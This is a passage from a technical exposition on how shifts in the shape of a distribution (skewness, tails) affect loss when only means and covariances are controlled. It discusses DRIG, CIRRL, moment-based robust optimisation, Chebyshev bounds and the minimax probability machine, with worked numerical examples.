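Decision trees satisfy the condition because their predictions are constant beyond the last split. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, satisfy it because they consist of finitely many straight pieces. The bound includes $E[Y^2]$, so if an analyst fixes only the moments of the input, the mechanism must also grow at most linearly, which the cubic tariff does not.

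If the model grows faster than linearly, there is no such bound. Suppose $Y = X$ and the model predicts $X + 0.1X^2$. Its loss is $0.01\,E[X^4]$, which is $0.01a^2$ when $X$ has rare values of $\pm a$. Exponential growth is worse, and it arises when analysts predict the logarithm of a price or an income and then convert the result back, as they often do. If the converted prediction is $e^X$, its mean square is $e^2$, or about 7.4, for normal $X$. For Laplace $X$ with the same variance, the mean square is infinite, and so is the expected loss if $Y$ has finite variance.

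A bound can also be too high to be very useful. Suppose a model predicts $Y = X$ perfectly between −3 and 3 but continues with slope $s$ outside that range. Its loss is $(s - 1)^2$ times that of the clipped model. For $s = 5$, the loss is 0.23 under Laplace inputs but can approach 16 in the worst case. The training data may not help the analyst find $s$, because 76% of samples of 100 normal values contain none outside that range.

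*Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) includes a small simulation of this kind. The true signal was $x + 0.2x^2$ with standard normal $x$, and the training set had 100 noisy points. The fitted nonlinear models stayed close to each other and to the true signal within the range of the training data, but outside it they diverged widely, in ways that depended on the activation function (the nonlinear function inside the model). Extending each model in a straight line from the edge of the training range brought it closer to the true signal.

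Another remedy is to build the nonlinearity into the inputs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) tries this with a network that predicts how bodies move under each other's gravity. Given the raw masses and positions, the network did poorly on masses and distances outside its training range. It did better when given an input equal to a mass times a displacement divided by the cube of the distance, which left only a linear function to learn. This remedy requires knowing the right formula in advance.

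### DRIG with nonlinear models

Shen and colleagues also try DRIG with nonlinear models. The objective has the same form, but they search over a class of functions, such as splines or neural networks, instead of over slopes. They prove no robustness guarantee for this version and leave the theory to future work.

In the simulations, a hidden feature $Z$ and the outcome follow a linear structural causal model, with interventions on both. The model's only input is a transformed version of $Z$, either the cube root, $X = Z^{1/3}$, or the softplus function, $X = \log(1 + e^Z)$, which is close to 0 for very negative $Z$ and close to $Z$ for large positive $Z$. All the nonlinear methods fitted cubic polynomials in $X$, and DRIG used $\gamma = 5$. Nonlinear DRIG had the lowest test error in both cases. Linear DRIG did reasonably well with the softplus, which is nearly linear over much of its range,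 and much worse with the cube root.

These simulations vary the strength of the test intervention but do not compare interventions of equal strength and different shapes, so they do not test whether shifts in higher moments cause harm. The growth rule suggests that the answer would differ between the cube root and the softplus. With the cube root, $X^3 = Z$, so a cubic polynomial in $X$ grows at most linearly in $Z$, and limits on the second moments of $Z$ and the outcome are enough to bound the harm. Those limits are not enough with the softplus, because a cubic polynomial in $X$ then grows like $Z^3$ for large positive $Z$.

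The proof of DRIG's guarantee also fails for nonlinear models, because it requires that the second moments of the noise determine the loss in each environment. A made-up example with a quadratic model illustrates this. In the reference environment, $X$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The second environment adds to $X$ an independent normal intervention with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is $X$ plus independent noise, and the model predicts $X + cX^2$, so its loss is the noise variance plus $c^2E[X^4]$. The fourth moment of $X$ is 3 in the reference environment and 12 in the second. With equal weights and $\gamma = 5$, DRIG's objective is the noise variance plus $25.5\,c^2$, since $3 + 2.5 \times 9 = 25.5$.

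For linear models, the same settings protect against every independent intervention with a mean square of up to 2.5. At that limit, a normal intervention gives $X$ a fourth moment of 36.75, and a Laplace intervention gives it one of 55.5. Both exceed the objective's figure of 25.5, so the objective understates the worst-case risk even if all interventions are normal. It still penalises the quadratic term more heavily than least squares on the pooled data, whose figure is 7.5, which may partly explain why nonlinear DRIG did well in the simulations.

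### Second moments, density ratios and covariate shift

The invented examples started from a given model. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) studies models fitted to a sample and then tested under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the expected outcome for given inputs stays the same. It examines the excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the true function.

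For linear regression, second moments are enough to control it, a result they credit to Lei and colleagues. If the true function is linear with slopes $b^\star$, a model with slopes $b$ has an excess loss of $(b - b^\star)^\top E[XX^\top](b - b^\star)$. So if

$$E_{\text{test}}[XX^\top] \preceq \nu\,E_{\text{train}}[XX^\top],$$

the excess loss on the test distribution is at most $\nu$ times that on the training distribution. For a change from normal to Laplace inputs with the same mean and variance, $\nu = 1$ and the excess loss doesn't rise at all. The result doesn't apply to the cubic tariff, because there the true function isn't linear.

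For other classes of functions, the standard guarantee uses the density ratio instead. Here $\nu$ is the smallest number such that no event is more than $\nu$ times as likely in the test environment as in training. This is much more demanding. When inputs change from normal to Laplace, the ratio of the densities is

$$\sqrt{\pi}\;e^{x^2/2 - \sqrt{2}\,|x|}.$$

The ratio of the test density to the training density is 2.3 at three standard deviations, 18 at four and 404 at five. It grows without limit, so the guarantee gives no bound. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a version for bounded functions that uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the mean of the density ratio under the test distribution, minus 1. That mean is infinite for this shift, so the second version gives no bound either.

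One of their bounds applies here. It also assumes bounded functions, but it requires only the probability, under the test distribution, that the density ratio exceeds a chosen level. When the distribution shifts from normal to Laplace, the ratio exceeds 18.5 only for values more than about 4 standard deviations from the mean, which make up 0.35% of the Laplace distribution. By the lemma behind the bound, the excess test loss is then at most 18.5 times the excess training loss plus 0.35% of the largest possible excess. If that largest excess is 4 and the excess training loss is 0.001, the excess test loss is at most 0.032. The actual harm may be much smaller than these upper limits.

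The paper is mainly about a model that adds a simple function of one input to a complex function of another. For example, a gas-bill model might add a simple function of the heating to a complex function of the building's floor plan. The ordinary guarantee multiplies the whole excess loss by the joint density ratio of the two inputs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that least squares estimates the simple part more accurately than the whole, apart from a component that the complex part can offset. They can therefore apply the joint ratio only to the simple part's smaller error, and the density ratio of the complex function's input alone to the rest.

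For one sufficiently complex class, the error of the whole model shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, while the error of the simple part can shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 observations, these rates give errors of 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that the functions are bounded and that the class for the complex part is rich enough to absorb the offsetting component.

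If the simple part is linear, second moments can replace the joint density ratio. Write $U$ for the simple input, $W$ for the complex one, and $\beta(W)$ for the average of $U$ given $W$ in training. The condition is

$$E_{\text{test}}\big[(U - \beta(W))(U - \beta(W))^\top\big] \preceq \nu\,E_{\text{train}}\big[(U - \beta(W))(U - \beta(W))^\top\big].$$

This $\nu$ can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite, for example when $U$ takes only whole-number values in training but any value in the test environment. If heating is unrelated to the floor plan in training, $\beta(W)$ is the average heating, and a shift that changes only the shape of the heating distribution leaves $\nu$ at 1. But if $\beta$ is a curve, the left-hand side can depend on more than the means and covariances of $U$ and $W$. Whatever the shape of $\beta$, the complex part still needs its density ratio.

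Simchowitz and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks and counted an input as simpler if networks made smaller errors on a task that involved it. In a simulated regression, the loss rose less when the simpler input shifted than when the other did. A network that classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds lost less accuracy when the mix of backgrounds changed than when the mix of birds did. A simulated robot arm, trained to push an object to a target, failed less often under increased variation in the object's mass than under increased variation in the damping of the arm's joints. The regression shift moved the means of the inputs and the robot shift raised their standard deviations, so neither result isolates an effect of higher moments.

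## How much harm is possible under other losses

Instead of squared error, a courier company may care about the average absolute error of its forecasts in minutes, and a bank about the share of loan applications its model misclassifies. Under these losses, a change in skewness or tails can alter the expected loss even if the model and the mechanism are linear. However, the largest possible change can be calculated exactly.

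### The lowest quadratic above the loss

Suppose an analyst knows only the mean $\mu$ and second-moment matrix $M$ of the data $Z$. These determine the average of any quadratic function of $Z$. If a quadratic $q$ is at least as large as the loss $\ell$ everywhere, the expected loss can't exceed the average of $q$ for any distribution with this mean and second-moment matrix. Many quadratics lie above a typical loss, and the one with the lowest average gives the tightest limit.

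Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that no tighter limit exists:

$$\sup_{P:\;E_P[Z]=\mu,\;E_P[ZZ^\top]=M} E_P[\ell(Z)] \;=\; \inf_{q \text{ quadratic},\; q \ge \ell} E[q(Z)].$$

The result requires that no weighted sum of the variables is constant and that the expected loss is never minus infinity. The second condition holds for any loss that can't be negative. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, earlier used convex optimisation to find the best possible bounds on probabilities when some moments are known.

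A distribution reaches the limit only if all its values lie where the quadratic touches the loss, since everywhere else the quadratic is higher. Most losses touch their best quadratic at only a few points, so a worst-case distribution often has just two or three possible values. For squared error, however, the best quadratic is the loss itself, so every distribution reaches the limit, as the quadratic identity implies.

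Quadratics that lie below the loss give the smallest possible expected loss in the same way. The table gives both bounds for a prediction error $r$ with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Loss | Normal | Laplace | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Best quadratic above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $r^2$ |
| Absolute error | 0.80 | 0.71 | just above 0 | 1 | $(1 + r^2)/2$ |
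| Chance of an error of 3 or more | 0.0027 | 0.014 | 0 | 1/9 | $r^2/9$ |
| Fourth power of the error | 3 | 6 | 1 | no limit | none |

The limit of 1/9 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most $1/k^2$ of a distribution lies $k$ or more standard deviations from its mean. Kuhn and colleagues show that a distribution on three points reaches this bound. For $k = 3$, the points are −3 and 3, with probability 1/18 each, and 0, with probability 8/9. The fourth power has no such limit because it eventually outgrows any quadratic. The earlier limit of 1 on the clipped model's loss also comes from a quadratic, $x^2$.

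### Smaller errors on average, but more large ones

A heavier tail can lower the average absolute error while making large errors more common. When the technician's sensor errors changed from normal to Laplace, the average absolute error fell by 11%, but errors of at least three standard deviations became five times as common. The variance stayed the same, so typical errors had to be smaller to offset the few larger ones. A manager who looked only at the average absolute error would think the sensor had improved.

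Changing the distribution's shape can also change which model is best. Under absolute error, the best single guess is the median rather than the mean. Suppose a courier's forecast errors, measured as actual minus predicted time, change from normal to a shifted exponential with the same mean of 0 and variance of 1. The average absolute error falls from 0.80 to 0.74, but the forecasts are no longer the best available. Most parcels now arrive a little earlier than predicted and a few arrive very late, so the median error is −0.31. Lowering every forecast by 0.31 would reduce the average absolute error further, to 0.69.

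DRIG trains on squared error, but no other linear model has a lower worst case under any loss that depends only on the error. The noise in DRIG's robustness set can have any shape, and for given slopes it can produce any error distribution whose mean square is within the worst-case squared error. DRIG minimizes that worst-case squared error, so every error distribution that can occur with its slopes can also occur with those of any other linear model.

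In the gas-bill example, the mean squared error of DRIG at the limit of its guarantee was 0.94, so at most 0.94/9, or about 10%, of the bills can differ from the prediction by 3 units or more. For least squares on the reference environment, the limit is 17%. If DRIG's errors were normal with mean 0, only 0.2% would be that large. The choice of slopes is the same for all these losses, but the guaranteed limit on the rate of large errors can be far above the rate under an ordinary distribution.

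### Classification and the one-sided bound

A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The margin is the distance between the total and the threshold, with a positive sign if the classification is correct and a negative sign if it is wrong.

Suppose the average margin is $d$ standard deviations above zero, and let $r$ be the margin's departure from its average, measured in standard deviations. An error then requires $r$ to be $-d$ or lower. To limit the chance of this, we need a quadratic that is at least 1 for those values and never negative. The best one is

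$$q(r) = \left(\frac{1 - dr}{1 + d^2}\right)^2.$$

Since $r$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $(1 - dr)^2$ is $1 + d^2$, so the average of $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + d^2}.$$

This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound. The quadratic touches the loss at $r = -d$ and $r = 1/d$, so the worst-case distribution takes only those two values, and the lower one has probability $1/(1 + d^2)$.

| Average margin, in standard deviations | Error rate if normal | Error rate if Laplace | Highest possible error rate |
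|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.72% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.17% | 5.9% |

At an average margin of 2, changing the distribution from normal to Laplace barely affects the error rate, but another change of shape could raise it from 2.3% to 20%. Widening the margin reduces the error rate under a normal distribution very quickly, but the highest possible error rate falls only slowly.

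### The minimax probability machine

Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this bound into a training method in *Minimax Probability Machine*. Their classifier minimises the highest error rate over all distributions in which each class has its given mean and covariance.

Suppose a farm sorts avocados by softness. Ripe ones have an average softness of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and unripe ones have an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The method puts the threshold at 6, which is two standard deviations from each average, so at most 20% of either class goes in the wrong crate. No other threshold has a lower worst case, because 20% of each class could have a softness of exactly 6, and any threshold would then put at least one of those groups in the wrong crate.

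With several inputs, the method also has to choose the weights $a$. Write $\mu_1, \Sigma_1$ and $\mu_2, \Sigma_2$ for the means and covariances of the two classes. The method finds the weights that maximise

$$\kappa = \frac{a^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_2)}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1 a} + \sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_2 a}},$$

and sets the threshold $\kappa$ standard deviations from both class averages. The highest possible error rate is then $1/(1 + \kappa^2)$. This is a convex problem, and solving it takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier.

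Lanckriet and colleagues also note that assuming normal data leads to the same boundary, because the normal error rate falls as $\kappa$ rises, just as the bound does. Only the calculated accuracy changes, from 80% to 97.7% for the avocados. So an analyst who wrongly assumed normal data and minimised the larger of the two error rates would still get the safest classifier, but be too confident in it.

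They tested the method on five standard datasets. The table lists the guaranteed accuracy and the test accuracy, averaged over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. The right-hand columns are for a version with a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries.

| Dataset | Guaranteed, linear | Actual, linear | Guaranteed, kernel | Actual, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (simulated) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 83.6% | 97.2% |
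| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 33.0% | 74.6% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The actual accuracy was always above the guarantee, often by a lot. For the diabetes data, the linear guarantee is below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. These tests used random splits of the same data, so they show how far the guarantee falls below actual accuracy on ordinary data, but not how the classifier performs after a shift.

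The guarantee also depends on the estimated means and covariances. *Sparse Greedy Minimax Probability Machine Classification* (Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues) states that the method assumes only that these estimates are good. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) allows for estimation errors by making a simple change to the input data.

The kernel version applies the bound to nonlinear features of the inputs, so its guarantee covers only shifts that preserve the means and covariances of those features. If the features were $x$ and $x^2$, for example, the variance of $x^2$ would depend on the fourth moment of $x$, so a change from normal to Laplace inputs would fall outside the guarantee.

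Some later variants let the two classes have different error rates, so assuming normal data can lead to a different boundary. *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines* (Maldonado, López and colleagues, 2026) compares worst-case and normal versions of several such methods. The normal versions performed best in 71% of cases, and their advantage was clearest on datasets with at least 1,000 samples. This suggests that protecting against every shape can reduce accuracy when the data are close to normal. The results don't show which version would do better if the shape changed after training.

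### Moment-based distributionally robust optimisation

The minimax probability machine is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case risk. In the moment-based branch, the worst-case risk covers every distribution whose moments satisfy the chosen limits, including skewed and heavy-tailed ones. A shift in higher moments therefore can't push the expected loss above the worst-case risk as long as the constrained moments stay within their limits.

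Kuhn and colleagues trace the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Suppose a loaf costs a baker 20p to make and sells for £1, and unsold loaves go to waste. Daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Scarf's rule is to bake 115 loaves, which guarantees an expected profit of at least £72 a day.

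In the worst case, demand is 90 loaves on 80% of days and 140 on the other 20%. The baker then sells an average of 95 loaves and spends £23 on baking, for a profit of £72. Under this distribution, baking any number of loaves from 90 to 140 gives the same profit and any other number gives less, so no decision can guarantee more than £72.

If demand were normal, the best number of loaves would be about 117, but baking the more cautious 115 would reduce the expected profit of £74.40 by only about 2p. The possible harm from shifts in higher moments is also small. With the mean and standard deviation fixed, the expected profit from 115 loaves always lies between £72 and £77, because each missed sale costs the baker the same amount. If the cost rose with the fourth power of the shortage, the expected profit could be arbitrarily low.

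In practice, the baker would have to estimate the mean and variance from past sales. Kuhn and colleagues describe how El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) allowed for this by placing upper and lower limits on each moment. Delage and Ye (2010) instead start from an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ and include every distribution that satisfies

$$(E[Z] - \hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(E[Z] - \hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad E[(Z - \hat\mu)(Z - \hat\mu)^\top] \preceq \gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

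The number $\gamma_1$ limits how far the true mean can be from the estimate, and $\gamma_2$ limits the spread around the estimate. With $\gamma_1 = 0.0225$, the baker's mean demand could be up to 3 loaves above or below 100. Delage and Ye show how to choose the two numbers so that the set contains the true distribution at any desired confidence level.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim (2014) extended the approach beyond means and covariances. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019), the 2014 framework can also include limits on higher moments, the median, and the average of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. An analyst with reason to believe that the tails won't get much heavier can therefore add that as a constraint on the set.

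DRIG's robustness set resembles Delage and Ye's, since both limit a second-moment matrix and leave the distribution's shape unrestricted. But as Sola and colleagues note, the analyst specifies a classical set in advance, whereas DRIG derives its limit from the training environments.

When the loss is squared error and the joint mean and covariance of inputs and outcome are fixed, no nonlinear model has a lower worst-case loss than the best linear model. One of the distributions with that mean and covariance is normal, and under it no model predicts better than the best linear one. The linear model has the same loss under all the other distributions, so its worst case is no higher than its loss under the normal distribution.

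*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) contains a related result for controllers, which repeatedly adjust a system to keep a quadratic cost low. One condition is that a normal distribution must be at least as close to the reference distribution as any other distribution with the same mean and covariance. Sets based only on the mean and covariance always meet this condition, because all distributions that share them count as equally close.

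### Ruling out implausible shapes

Few real bakeries have a demand of exactly 90 or 140 every day. Kuhn and colleagues note that moment-based sets always include some implausible distributions, which an analyst with plenty of past data could safely rule out. More data makes the estimates of the mean and covariance more accurate, but the set still contains every distribution that fits them. This is one reason researchers developed sets based on the distance between whole distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance.

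Another option is to keep the moment constraints and also restrict the distribution's shape. Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn (2014), in *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming*, argue that Chebyshev-type limits are too pessimistic because the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on separate points. They require the distribution to be unimodal (single-peaked) and show that the resulting limits are still practical to compute.

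If one variable's distribution is symmetric around a single peak at 0, it is a mixture of uniform distributions centred on 0, possibly with some probability at 0 itself. A uniform distribution from $-v$ to $v$ has variance $v^2/3$ and, if $v$ is more than 3, puts a share $1 - 3/v$ of its values beyond 3 in absolute value. The ratio of this share to the variance is highest at $v = 4.5$, where it equals 4/81. If the total variance is 1, at most 4/81 of the values (4.9%) can therefore be that far out, compared with 11.1% under Chebyshev's inequality.

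The table shows how much such assumptions help in two examples. The first is the time a commuter should allow if she wants to be late on at most 5% of mornings and her journey takes 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The second is the highest possible error rate for a classifier with an average margin of 2 standard deviations.

| What she assumes about the shape | Time to allow | Highest error rate at a margin of 2 |
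|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.8 minutes | 20% |
| Symmetric | 55.8 minutes | 12.5% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 50.5 minutes | 5.6% |
| Normal | 48.2 minutes | 2.3% |

Requiring the distribution to be symmetric and have a single peak removes most of the gap between the normal distribution and the worst case. Sola and colleagues cite Popescu (2005) and Zhen and colleagues (2025) as examples of work that builds such properties into moment-based sets.

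Limiting a further moment helps most with very large errors. If an error $r$ has mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis $K$, then $r^2$ has mean 1 and variance $K - 1$, and the one-sided bound applied to $r^2$ gives

$$P(|r| \ge t) \le \frac{K - 1}{K - 1 + (t^2 - 1)^2} \qquad \text{for } t > 1.$$

For a kurtosis of 6, the limit on errors of 3 or more falls from 11.1% to 7.2%. For errors of 6 or more, it falls from 2.8% to 0.4%.

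*Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) presents a method for designing structures under uncertain conditions. The method uses a mean and covariance to define the set of possible distributions, and adds a small entropy term that penalises distributions that differ from a normal one with the same moments. This term is meant to make the problem easier to solve, but it also rules out distributions supported on only a few points, because their entropy relative to a normal distribution is infinite.

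Some restrictions make the worst case harder to find. A baker with many products, for instance, might want to exclude negative values because demand can't be negative. *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Mean-Covariance Ambiguity Set and Half-Space Support* (2023) cites the result that finding the worst case under such limits is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large problem quickly. The paper derives exact solutions for two variables, including the largest expected shortage when two products draw on the same stock.

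*Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) studies requirements that, like the commuter's, must hold with a stated probability, in problems whose uncertain data are complex numbers. It derives conditions that guarantee this probability whatever the distribution's shape, when the mean and covariance are known exactly, when only the mean is known exactly, and when both are known only within limits.

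Each assumption about shape also means the guarantee covers fewer shifts. Suppose the commuter assumes a symmetric distribution with a single peak and allows 50.5 minutes. Then roadworks begin near a level crossing. Her journey now takes 38 minutes 20 seconds on nine mornings out of ten, and 55 minutes on the tenth, when she has to wait for a train. The mean is still 40 minutes and the standard deviation still 5, but she is late on 10% of mornings, twice as often as she wanted. If she had allowed 61.8 minutes, she would have been on time every day.

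## Conditions under which two moments are enough again

The worst cases in the last two sections arose because the distribution could take any shape consistent with its mean and covariance. With stronger assumptions about the distribution, the features or the number of inputs, the mean and covariance may again determine the loss, exactly or approximately.

### Distributions from one family

If the data are normal before and after a shift, their mean and covariance determine the whole distribution. Two test environments with the same means and covariances then have the same distribution, so any given model and loss function give the same expected loss in both. If the analyst fixes only the moments of the inputs, this holds only if the mechanism also stays the same. Under the cubic gas tariff, for example, the prediction $1.3X$ has a loss of 0.06 in every building where heating is normal with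 mean 0 and variance 1.

Elliptical distributions extend this result beyond the normal. Sampling from one means picking a direction, with all directions equally likely, going a random distance in that direction, and then stretching, rotating and moving the resulting point. The mean sets the position and the covariance sets the stretching and rotation, so only the distribution of the distance, called the radial shape, can still vary. If the radial shape stays fixed, the mean and covariance again determine the whole distribution.

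The multivariate t distribution shows what happens when the radial shape changes. It arises from dividing a normal vector by a random factor shared by all the variables, so the variables tend to be extreme together. A number called the degrees of freedom controls how much this factor varies, and lower values give fatter tails. The table gives the error rate of a linear classifier when the margins follow a t distribution, rescaled to keep the mean and variance the same.

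| Distribution | Kurtosis | Error rate at an average margin of 2 standard deviations | At 3 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 4 | 2.5% | 0.37% | 0.06% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 2.5% | 0.59% | 0.18% |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | 2.0% | 0.69% | 0.31% |

The degrees of freedom hardly affect the error rate at a margin of 2, but at a margin of 4, errors are about 100 times as common with 3 degrees of freedom as with the normal distribution.

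Although this kind of shift can raise the expected loss, it doesn't change which linear model is best. Under an elliptical distribution, the distributions of weighted sums of the variables differ only in their mean and standard deviation. So for any loss that grows with the size of the error, the best linear regression model among those whose errors average 0 is the one whose errors have the smallest standard deviation, whatever the number of degrees of freedom. Under squared error, no nonlinear model does better either, because the average outcome for given inputs is a linear function of the inputs.

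Where two moments are enough, the loss may still depend on them in a complicated way. For example, DRIG's objective understated the worst-case risk of the quadratic model even when every intervention was normal, because the fourth moment of a normal variable grows with the square of its variance.

The other is that an intervention can easily take the data out of the family. Suppose the noise in the gas-bill example is normal and the landlord adds a t-distributed change to the heating. The heating now has fat tails, but the noise in the bill is still normal. Both are weighted sums of the variables, and their distributions have different shapes, so the joint distribution is no longer elliptical.

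### A linear predictor on learned features

The quadratic identity holds for any list of inputs, including features that a neural network computes from the raw data. If the means and covariances of the features and the outcome stay fixed, so does the expected squared error of every linear predictor that uses those features.

As with the kernel classifiers earlier, a change in the shape of the raw input distribution usually changes the covariance of the features. A useful guarantee therefore needs features on which shifts have a simple effect.

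CIRRL (Causality-Inspired Robustness via Representation Learning), the method of Sola and colleagues, tries to find such features. It assumes that an unknown function $\phi^*$ turns the measured inputs into a smaller or equal number of hidden features, and that in environment $e$ these features and the outcome satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix}\phi^*(X^e)\\ Y^e\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix}\phi^*(X^e)\\ Y^e\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + \delta^e.$$

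The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and the same distribution in every environment, and the intervention $\delta^e$ is independent of it. $\delta^e$ is 0 in the reference environment.

The first step is to train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each set of inputs into a few features, and the decoder reconstructs the inputs from those features and some random noise. Training minimises the average distance between the inputs and their reconstruction, minus half the average distance between two reconstructions from the same features. The second term keeps the decoder from learning to produce one central reconstruction every time, so the reconstructions are as varied as the real data.

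A third network takes an environment's label and generates normally distributed features for it. An extra penalty pushes the encoder's features in each environment towards this distribution.

Even with unlimited data, the encoder can recover the hidden features only up to an affine map, which multiplies them by an invertible matrix and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This ambiguity does no harm here, because a linear predictor can adjust its slopes to compensate.

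Sola and colleagues cite two results that guarantee this kind of recovery. A theorem of Kivva and colleagues applies when the hidden features follow a mixture of normal distributions and the decoder is piecewise linear and nearly one-to-one. A result of Ahuja and colleagues applies when the decoder is a polynomial and the reconstruction is perfect. The first result relies on the whole shape of the training distribution, so an analyst may need to know much more than two moments to find the features, even though the final predictor needs only two. If the true features aren't close to a mixture of normals, the penalty could lead the encoder to distort them to resemble one.

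The second step subtracts the averages in the reference environment from the features and the outcome, and then applies DRIG. Sola and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, if the learned features are an affine map of the true ones, DRIG's objective equals the largest expected loss over all test interventions $v$ that are independent of $\varepsilon$ and satisfy

$$E[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma\sum_e \omega^e E[\delta^e\delta^{e\top}].$$

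The proof is the one for linear models, with features in place of inputs, so the skewness and tails of $v$ play no part.

In practice, the learned features will be only approximately right. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study hidden features when the model's assumptions are slightly wrong. They show that the function that produces the measured inputs can be identified up to a linear map and small errors if it nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points.

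But an error that is small on the training data can be large in the tails. If the encoder adds a slight nonlinear distortion to a hidden feature, a linear predictor that uses the feature can behave like the earlier model, which predicted $X + 0.1X^2$ instead of $X$ and had no upper limit on its loss. So Proposition 1 protects against changes in the distribution's shape only to the extent that the features stay accurate where the new data fall.

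### Whether the noise and the shift have to be elliptical

Proposition 1 covers only predictors that are linear in the features. Sola and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that CIRRL has the lowest worst-case risk of any function of the inputs with a finite mean square. This theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ and $v$ are elliptical and that the average of $v$ affects the outcome only through the features. Elliptical distributions make the average outcome a linear function of the features, so a nonlinear predictor has no advantage.

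In a simulation, Sola and colleagues test what happens when the shift isn't elliptical. They generate two hidden features and turn them into ten measured inputs with a polynomial. The training data consist of one reference environment and four with normally distributed interventions, each with 2,000 samples. In the test data, the hidden features follow either a normal or a chi-squared distribution, the latter of which is skewed to the right.

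Sola and colleagues compare CIRRL with two neural networks. One minimises the average training loss, and the other uses invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same predictor is best in every environment. They report that CIRRL did not do significantly worse relative to these networks under the chi-squared shift, and conclude that the elliptical assumption is probably not essential.

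The simulation is weak evidence for this. If the features are correct, Proposition 1 already implies that CIRRL's expected loss depends only on the second moments of the shift, so we would expect a good result under a chi-squared shift even without Theorem 3. The simulation does test whether the learned features stay accurate on skewed data, but it doesn't compare CIRRL with the best possible nonlinear predictor, the comparison the elliptical assumption is for.

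The simulation also doesn't seem to isolate the effect of shape. For the normal test data, the appendix gives a formula that sets the second-moment matrix of the intervention exactly, but it describes no such matching for the chi-squared data. The main text gives only a rough correspondence between the degrees of freedom and the sum of the absolute values of $v$. A chi-squared variable with $m$ degrees of freedom has mean $m$ and variance $2m$, so changing $m$ changes its mean, variance and skewness together. In the appendix's version with t-distributed data, converting to a t distribution multiplies the covariance by $\nu/(\nu - 2)$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. With 5 degrees of freedom, the covariance increases by two thirds.

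A direct argument separates the shift from the noise. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is normal and the robustness set includes shifts of every shape. One of those shifts is normal, with mean 0 and the largest second-moment matrix the set allows. As in the earlier result for fixed means and covariances, this normal case ensures that no nonlinear model has a lower worst-case risk than the best linear predictor on the features, so the shift doesn't have to be elliptical.

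One example is the landlord who leaves 98% of the thermostats alone and turns the rest up by 12.5 units. If the noise is normal, an analyst who knew about this shift could tell from the heating which households the landlord had changed, and subtract the 12.5 units before predicting their bills. The loss would be about 0.75, compared with 0.94 for DRIG. But under a normal shift with the same mean square, almost no household would be far enough from the usual level to trigger the correction. The analyst's curved predictor would then have a loss of about 1.53, while DRIG's would still be 0.94.

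The shape of the noise does matter. Suppose that in the gas-bill example $\varepsilon_X$ is normal and $\varepsilon_Y = (\varepsilon_X^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so that $\varepsilon_X$ determines $\varepsilon_Y$ even though their covariance is zero. The best linear predictor is $2X$, with a loss of 1. Another predictor adds $(X^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$ to $2X$, with the added term held constant once $X$ is more than 3 units from 0. Its worst-case risk is below 0.3 if the landlord's changes have a mean square of at most 0.01. So Sola and colleagues could drop the elliptical assumption for the shift when the noise is normal, but they couldn't drop it for the noise without replacing it with another assumption.

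The proof has a related gap. It treats $\varepsilon + v$ as elliptical, but the sum of two independent elliptical vectors generally isn't elliptical unless both are normal or their covariance matrices are proportional. The argument above avoids the problem when the noise is normal.

### Scores that sum many inputs

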